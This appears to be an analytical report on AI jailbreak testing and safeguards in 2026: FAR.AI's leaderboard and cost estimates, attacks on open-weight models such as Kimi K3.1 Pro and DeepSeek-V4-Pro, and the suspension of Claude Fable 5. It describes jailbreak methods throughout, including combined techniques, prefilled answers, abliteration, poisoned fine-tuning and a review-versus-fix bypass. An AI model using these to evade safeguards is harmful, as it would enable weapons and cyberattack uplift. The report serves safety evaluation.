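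### Recombining known jailbreaks

The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 package a harmful request, for example as part of a story or an unfinished document. The other 44 add something, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

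The 360 requests were split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful purpose. The other half give no purpose but ask for technical details with little innocent use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. Their review makes it less likely that the set includes requests that aren't clearly harmful, as some older jailbreak tests did, although the experts sometimes disagreed about chemistry and explosives.

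Trying every combination with every request on four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain. It stayed in the running for a domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests in that domain, and again kept those that worked on at least half.
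3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage alone used 240,000 prompts. A language model judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details the researchers had listed in advance.

When people checked 600 answers, they found that this judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At those error rates, a combination that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and fail the last stage. The researchers deliberately balanced the sample, so the effect in the full test may be smaller, but the number of jailbreaks they report is probably too low.

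### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak in the random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 (estimate) | over $14,000 (estimate) |

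The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks far more often than random ones were. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any one model, and doing so might raise these shares further.

However, the expert's attacks worked best in nearly the same domains as random attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert did not find new kinds of weakness. A developer could therefore find where a model is weak with a cheap automated search instead of hiring an expert.

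The table includes any combination that worked in at least one domain. Most combinations from the random search worked in only one, and none was universal in biology against any of the four models. FAR.AI overstated this result when it announced that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information in every domain.

Fixing a model's safeguards in one domain does not fix them in the others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in any domain. When Fable 5's classifiers pass an attacker on to Opus 4.8, the attacker therefore still faces strong safeguards.

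### How to put a price on a jailbreak

The researchers spent about $3,700 attacking Grok 4.5 at random and found 63 jailbreaks, which gives the figure of $58 per jailbreak. One advantage of measuring cost instead of attack success rate is that every failed try adds to the total, so an attacker can't look better just by trying more often.

But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and the 63 could be small variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate of what it costs to find the first one:

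cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. If it passes, the attacker tries it on 95 more. With 103 requests in total, the attacker can usually tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. If a share *s* of combinations pass the first check, then on average

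attempts per combination = 8 + 95*s*

For example, suppose an attempt costs one cent, 10% of combinations pass the first check and 2% are universal. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations on average, which costs $8.75. Without the first check, it would cost $51.50. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and it rises if they resemble each other, because a cluster of similar successes is harder to find than one of several scattered ones.

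| Estimated cost of the first universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

These estimates are higher than the simple averages. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the announcement gives $24, compared with $206 here. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" also mixes the two methods, comparing a simple average for Grok 4.5 with a minimum for Fable 5 from the second method. If we use the second method throughout and leave out biology, Fable 5 still costs at least 69 to 139 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

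These figures cover only what the company charges for using its model, not the work of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing accounts that the company closes. Thousands of requests about weapons from one account should be easy to notice, so a real search could be slower and more expensive. The figures are more useful for ranking models than as prices, because the dollar amounts changed when the researchers varied their assumptions but the ranking did not.

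### What it means to find none

If a share *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that *n* random ones include none is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *n* = 1,000, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The random search therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in any given domain. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

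That is much lower than the 6.3% for Grok 4.5 or the 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the search could still have missed many working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures also suggest that working jailbreaks are rare, though the formula does not apply to those failures because the expert did not choose at random.

The estimated minimum of $14,000 is based on the same reasoning, so it depends heavily on the size of the search. If the researchers had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled, even though the models were the same. It also can't be used to distinguish Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or either of them from Grok 4.5 in biology.

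More importantly, the estimate applies only to the kind of attacks FAR.AI tried. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because these cost much more to run, but such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models. In Cisco's tests, Conley and Chang found that the success rates of single-message attacks and adaptive conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of 15 models. In June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure."

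The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the institute's experts can study one system for hours and invent new attacks. The institute compared the biological safeguards of two systems. Its experts jailbroke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but they needed more than 7 hours for the later one because they had to develop a new jailbreak. FAR.AI's method would probably have found the first weakness but might well have missed the second.

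The 40-fold increase comes from only two systems and from biology, one of the domains that companies defend best. The institute saw much less progress in other domains and at some other companies. Still, if an expert's time costs $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, so $14,000 is not a minimum price for skilled attackers.

### A minimum standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a company must protect its model well enough that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Passing shows only that the cheapest attacks don't work. FAR.AI based the standard on defenses that other companies already use in their products, so a company that fails can't easily call it unrealistic.

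Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read a model's activations or hidden reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning has an advantage because an attacker can tell a model to disguise its answer in code, but a company can train the model not to apply such instructions to its hidden reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning will help less if models keep getting better at solving problems without writing down their steps.

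FAR.AI calls the weaknesses fixable, and they probably are, but fixing them will take time. Anthropic and OpenAI had each worked on layered defenses for about a year or more before these tests. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with FAR.AI about the results, describes FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, as having been fairly pessimistic until recently about whether such defenses could work.

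The standard includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. It also sets the same requirement for every model, although a more capable model could do more damage once jailbroken. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve.

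All four companies now have newer versions of their models, and later tests suggest that the differences between companies can change. The security company F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August. But F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later put Grok 4.7 High in third place, ahead of Claude Opus 5. Either xAI improved its safeguards a lot or the new model is good at resisting F5's particular attacks.

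Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. One success on one request is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't show whether either model would pass FAR.AI's test.

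### Refusals, blocks and harmless requests

FAR.AI tested each model as its provider sells it, so the results combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's software, which can stop a request before the model writes anything. The table shows how often providers blocked the technical requests when FAR.AI sent them without a jailbreak.

| Blocked by the provider | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
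|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 5.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain where all four providers blocked most requests, and the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. Blocking probably contributed to this, but it doesn't guarantee protection. xAI blocked more than a third of the chemistry requests, yet chemistry was still the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok 4.5 by the second cost estimate.

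Anthropic blocked every request to Fable 5, so we can't tell from this test how well the model would refuse on its own. OpenAI blocked few requests to GPT-5.6 Sol about chemistry or explosives, yet no universal jailbreak worked on those topics either, so the model's own refusals or a filter on its answers must have stopped most attacks.

A block protects only one route to the model. If someone steals the weights, or a company offers the model to some customers without the filter, only the model's own refusals remain. A block is also easier to change than a refusal, since a company can adjust its filter without retraining the model.

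Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1 that takes account of this (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any blocks those services apply. It runs open-weight models itself without any classifiers, because a motivated attacker would do the same. The index compares the protection an attacker would face, so a low score for an open model doesn't necessarily mean that its developer trained it badly.

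Unlike FAR.AI's standard, the Safety Index also includes harmless requests. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of related harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. For example, if the index were a weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.

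The index combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own, which uses common jailbreak techniques. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment, such as political bias. This makes the scores harder to dispute, but refusing too much and refusing too little are hardest to balance in less clear-cut cases, such as a security professional's request for an exploit.

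Models that are good at refusing dangerous requests vary widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on questions about biological research in May 2026. Nine refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but these nine also refused from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless ones. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from the provider's filter rather than from the model judging each case.

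Grok 4.20 was the best of the 19 models at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, while its successor, Grok 4.5, was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested. These are different versions, but one model could easily have both properties, because a model that judges honest questions well may still be fooled by someone trying to deceive it.

### Does safety depend on the weakest model?

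FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest leading model attackers can reach. Someone who picks two of the four models FAR.AI tested at random has a five in six chance of picking at least one that FAR.AI could jailbreak.

On this view, making the best model safer achieves little. An attacker who needs help that all four models can give can use the cheapest jailbreak, which costs about $58, and further improvements to Fable 5 would not change that. If xAI fixed Grok 4.5, the cost would rise to $278. It would exceed $14,000 only if Google also fixed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

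The obvious objection is that a weaker model may not be able to give the help that the attacker needs. The relevant cost is therefore

cost of help with a task = lowest jailbreak cost among available models that can do the task

Some tasks require skill that few models have. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra nearly always succeeded. An attacker who needs that level of skill gains little from a cheap jailbreak of an older model, so the safeguards on the newest model matter a great deal.

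For other tasks, many models are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that every leading model it tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the AI-assisted cyberattacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency saw in late 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, and exploiting those doesn't require the best model either. FAR.AI's argument is much stronger for this kind of misuse.

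FAR.AI's results don't show which kind matters more, because the researchers checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct or how much they would help. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November to grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The leaderboard measures something like scope and ease of deployment, but not capability gain. Without that, nobody can tell whether a $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is more dangerous than a jailbreak of Fable 5 that costs hundreds of times as much.

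The leaderboard covers only closed models, so it may not include the available model with the weakest safeguards. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time.

Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so abilities that only the best-protected models have today will later appear in models with weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards can't prevent this, but argues that strong ones on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer," a period in which defenders can prepare before attackers get the same abilities cheaply. In 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a leading model might give defenders about that much time, which is enough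 to repair a lot of vulnerable software but probably not to develop a new vaccine.

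## DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro: safeguards on open-weight models

Safeguards on closed models give defenders extra time only until an open-weight model reaches the same level of ability. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model matches or approaches the strongest closed models on tests of coding, knowledge and agentic tasks. It refuses nearly all openly stated harmful requests, but an attacker can get it to answer nearly all of them by adding the same short text to each one.

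### Near-perfect refusals that fail under attack

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% of requests that used a jailbreak. The jailbreak worked in every domain tested. In this test and an earlier one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI either invented a situation in which the safety rules did not apply or wrote the opening of the model's answer itself.

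In FAR.AI's July test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused direct requests about as reliably, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. A test of direct requests alone would have made the two models look about equally safe.

The attack on Kimi uses the same text for every request, so anyone can copy it and expect most attempts to succeed. But the 99.4% figure is a maximum, so the average may be lower.

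DeepSeek's earlier model, R1, was easy to jailbreak without a filter. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three simple attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, then succeeded on 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of requests respectively. Somebody had already posted the quickest attack on social media as a jailbreak for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes.

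FAR.AI did not publish how many requests it used or how it judged the answers, and the judge can greatly change the success rate. But FAR.AI also found that V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so a stricter judge would probably still have counted many of its answers as harmful.

FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have added a filter like the one it built for R1. The hosted V4-Pro's weakness was therefore partly a choice that DeepSeek could reverse. DeepSeek cannot add a filter to the copies that people have downloaded.

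### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network.

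However, Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leading closed models. The table combines the institutes' results with exact exploit scores from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits from 41 known flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
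| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 runs | 6 or 7 in 10 runs |

All 41 flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, so the exploit scores may not carry over to other software. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for noisy attacks. Still, the institutes concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 could break into small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have about an 88% chance of at least one complete attack, but a single success is not enough to establish that rate.

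The institutes had turned off the US models' external safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A real attacker has to choose between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that may refuse or whose provider may close the attacker's account. Against an easy target, the weaker model may be the better choice.

Kimi K3 helped with hacking, while its successor refuses 99.7% of direct requests. Moonshot may have improved the refusals, but the two tests also used different kinds of requests. A request for help with an attack sounds harmful, while a technical task such as developing an exploit for a known flaw looks like routine security work.

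A pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, found similarly uneven refusals in July 2026. The testers sent single messages, without jailbreaks, to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

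About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave more help with weapons or attacks than an ordinary web search would. This comparison comes closer to measuring capability gain than most jailbreak tests do. The organization treats its figures as lower bounds because a real attacker would keep trying after a refusal. But the pilot included small models that nobody would choose for difficult work, and some requests stated a research purpose that could be genuine, so a third may not underestimate how often leading models fail.

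In the pilot, closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight models with their refusals intact. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's closed model Claude did best. Two other open-weight models, whose refusals other people had deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

### How people remove the safeguards

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work because a company runs the model and every request passes through its computers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. They also control the text that the model continues, so the developer can't stop them from writing the start of the model's answer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer can still train the model to refuse requests before releasing it, but that people with access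 to the weights can often easily undo this training.

One way to remove an open-weight model's refusals is to fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples in which it answers harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that this could cut the refusal rate of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%, using a single graphics card and less than $200. Training a model to reason and follow instructions takes vastly more data and computing power, so an attacker who removes the refusals gets those abilities for very little money.

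Someone who has the weights can also edit them directly, without training on harmful examples. In an experiment, Zhao and colleagues got Qwen3-14B to answer most harmful requests by removing the refusal direction from its activations. Editing the weights can make a similar change permanent. People call this "abliteration," and they share the altered models on the same sites as the originals.

Abliteration gets harder as models grow, and it can damage a model's other abilities. In July 2026, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin reported removing refusals from Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, so size alone does not prevent abliteration. How well newer models resist it is not publicly known. Tech Against Terrorism has asked developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and to publish the results. As of July, it knew of no major open-weight release with such a test.

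Size is also a practical obstacle. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, which is more memory than any ordinary home computer has. But a criminal group could rent servers, or a hosting company could offer an altered copy to anyone with an account. Most users of very large open models rely on hosting companies, which could run classifiers and check their customers as Anthropic does. This would protect against casual misuse, but an attacker can look for a host that does neither.

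The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall or repair copies that people have downloaded. FAR.AI published its attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 9, days after the weights came out. Moonshot can block the attack on its own service and train a more resistant successor, but every downloaded copy will stay vulnerable. If attackers use a jailbreak 100 times a day, they get 1,000 attempts on a closed model that is fixed after ten days, and 73,000 on an open model that stays in use for two years.

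Those later attempts may do less harm. Software makers will have repaired many of the flaws the model can exploit, and attackers may have switched to better models. Instructions for a biological weapon don't become outdated in the same way, so permanence matters more in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Fine-tuning attacks on closed models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. In *Illusory Safety* (early 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used these services to attack GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They applied the same method to the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

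Their method combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. They added the same jailbreak phrase to every training example, so the model learned to comply when the phrase appeared. They suspect this works well because the training repeatedly acts on one weak point instead of spreading its effect over many.

OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data, but the researchers evaded the screening by hiding a small number of harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. Google did not block harmful data. Before the training, all four models refused nearly every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful answers are. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

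A high score of this kind doesn't always mean the answers are useful. One version of the R1 model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but the researchers read its output and found that it had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. They reported a different version after checking that it typically gave detailed answers.

All of these models are long out of date, and the companies may have closed the gap since. A fine-tuned closed model still runs on the company's computers, so the company can filter its answers. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter would have stopped these attacks. A company can also stop offering fine-tuning for its most capable models, or offer it only to customers it has checked.

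The researchers recommend that anyone assessing a model that others can fine-tune assume it will help with any request as well as it can. They call this testing the model's "evil twin." The advice seems right for open-weight models, because the number of refusals hardly matters if an attacker can remove them, and the risk then depends mainly on what the model can do. It is somewhat too pessimistic for closed models, because it ignores filters that fine-tuning can't remove.

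### Keeping hacking out of the training data

A developer could therefore try to make the model itself less able to do harm, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training grew. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

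Moonshot then compared this model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its protections switched on. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open models.

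| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one Kimi model to the next. The filtering reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

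An attacker can also make up for part of the loss by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would solve about 96% of them in six attempts, which is more than the unfiltered version solves in three. But the released model probably can't solve some tasks no matter how often it tries, so extra attempts would help less than this.

Removing the data may have had a limited effect because exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that can follow a large program and work out why it crashes already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Filtering the data from the start of training might have a larger effect. Filtering should also work better when the danger comes from specific facts that a model rarely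 needs for anything else, as may be true of some steps in making a biological weapon.

Filtering still has an important advantage over refusals because a jailbreak can't supply abilities that the model lacks. Someone with the weights could train the missing skills back in, but would need suitable data and more computing power than removing refusals takes. Moonshot's comparison suggests that restoring everything it filtered out would raise the score by about 9.5 points, so most attackers might not bother.

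These are the company's own numbers. AISI published independent results on December 8 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the one used to test Kimi K3. The released model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, although neither could complete the hardest network.

In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests, even after its developer had tried to reduce its hacking skills.

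### The case for open release

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders because more organizations can use them to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A hospital or a small company may not qualify for the restricted programs through which Anthropic offers its strongest security models. But the filtering partly weakens this argument, because the skills that Moonshot reduced are also useful for finding and fixing flaws.

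Organizations have other good reasons to want open models. They can run one on their own computers without sharing private data, adapt it to a special task, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. They may also save a lot of money. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the attack, but a buyer could run it about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. The low price also lets attackers afford more attempts.

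Safety research also depends on open weights. Yong and Bach needed them to measure how an excuse affects a model internally, and Zhao and colleagues needed them to disable attention heads. Much of what outsiders know about why refusals fail comes from open models, and developers of closed models can use that knowledge to improve their own.

The harm from a release also depends on what attackers already have. If DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at exploiting software flaws, an attacker who can use V4.1-Flash gains little from Kimi for that purpose. One developer who holds back also achieves little if another does not, because, as FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, attackers can go to the least protected model that can do the job.

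Supporters of open release can add that keeping models closed delays wider access to their capabilities by only a few months. In July, AISI found that the best open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. On its 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the most capable open model in cybersecurity, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the large jump that closed models had made in April. Its December results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro has largely matched it, and that the gap has stayed about the same.

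A few months can still be valuable in cybersecurity, though less so in biology. But the time only helps if defenders use it, and many organizations are slow to install patches.

Moonshot's release rule is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, Moonshot never gives attackers the strongest model available. But the limit rises whenever a closed model improves, so the rule would eventually permit releasing a model of any ability, however dangerous. It also treats a closed model behind classifiers as if its abilities were already available to everyone.

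A fixed limit would avoid this problem. A developer would decide in advance which abilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards, test the model with its refusals removed, and keep the weights private if it had those abilities. However, defenders and researchers would also have to do without the best open models, perhaps permanently, and a developer who adopted the limit alone would lose users to competitors. Governments could apply one limit to every developer in their country. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

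## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government had it suspended for all users when it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. This was possible because Fable 5 was a closed model, which Anthropic could switch off. No leading model had been taken off the market because of a jailbreak before. Officials treated the finding as a threat to national security, while Anthropic argued that older models could do the same work without a jailbreak.

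### From a phone call to a shutdown

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of it on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models because attackers might use them against the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too.

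Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
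| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic cuts off access for all users |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

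Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground." It relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI services, and US courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. No court had to decide whether the order was lawful, because the two sides settled the dispute within three weeks.

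### What the government said

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Most of the government's case comes from what officials told reporters, and much of it is about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

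Anthropic's side gives a different account. A source told Axios that Anthropic was told of a national security threat on the 1 p.m. call but given no further details. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Nearly all of these people spoke anonymously and had an interest in blaming the other side, so it's hard to know how much warning Anthropic had.

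The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order, which also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model to vetted partners with the cybersecurity safeguards already removed, so there were none for a jailbreak to bypass. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

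The administration had also spent months fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. This context makes the order weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, though it doesn't show that officials were insincere about it.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The best public description of the finding comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created early programs that pay outsiders to report software flaws. Anthropic showed her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. She has said Anthropic is not paying her.

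According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

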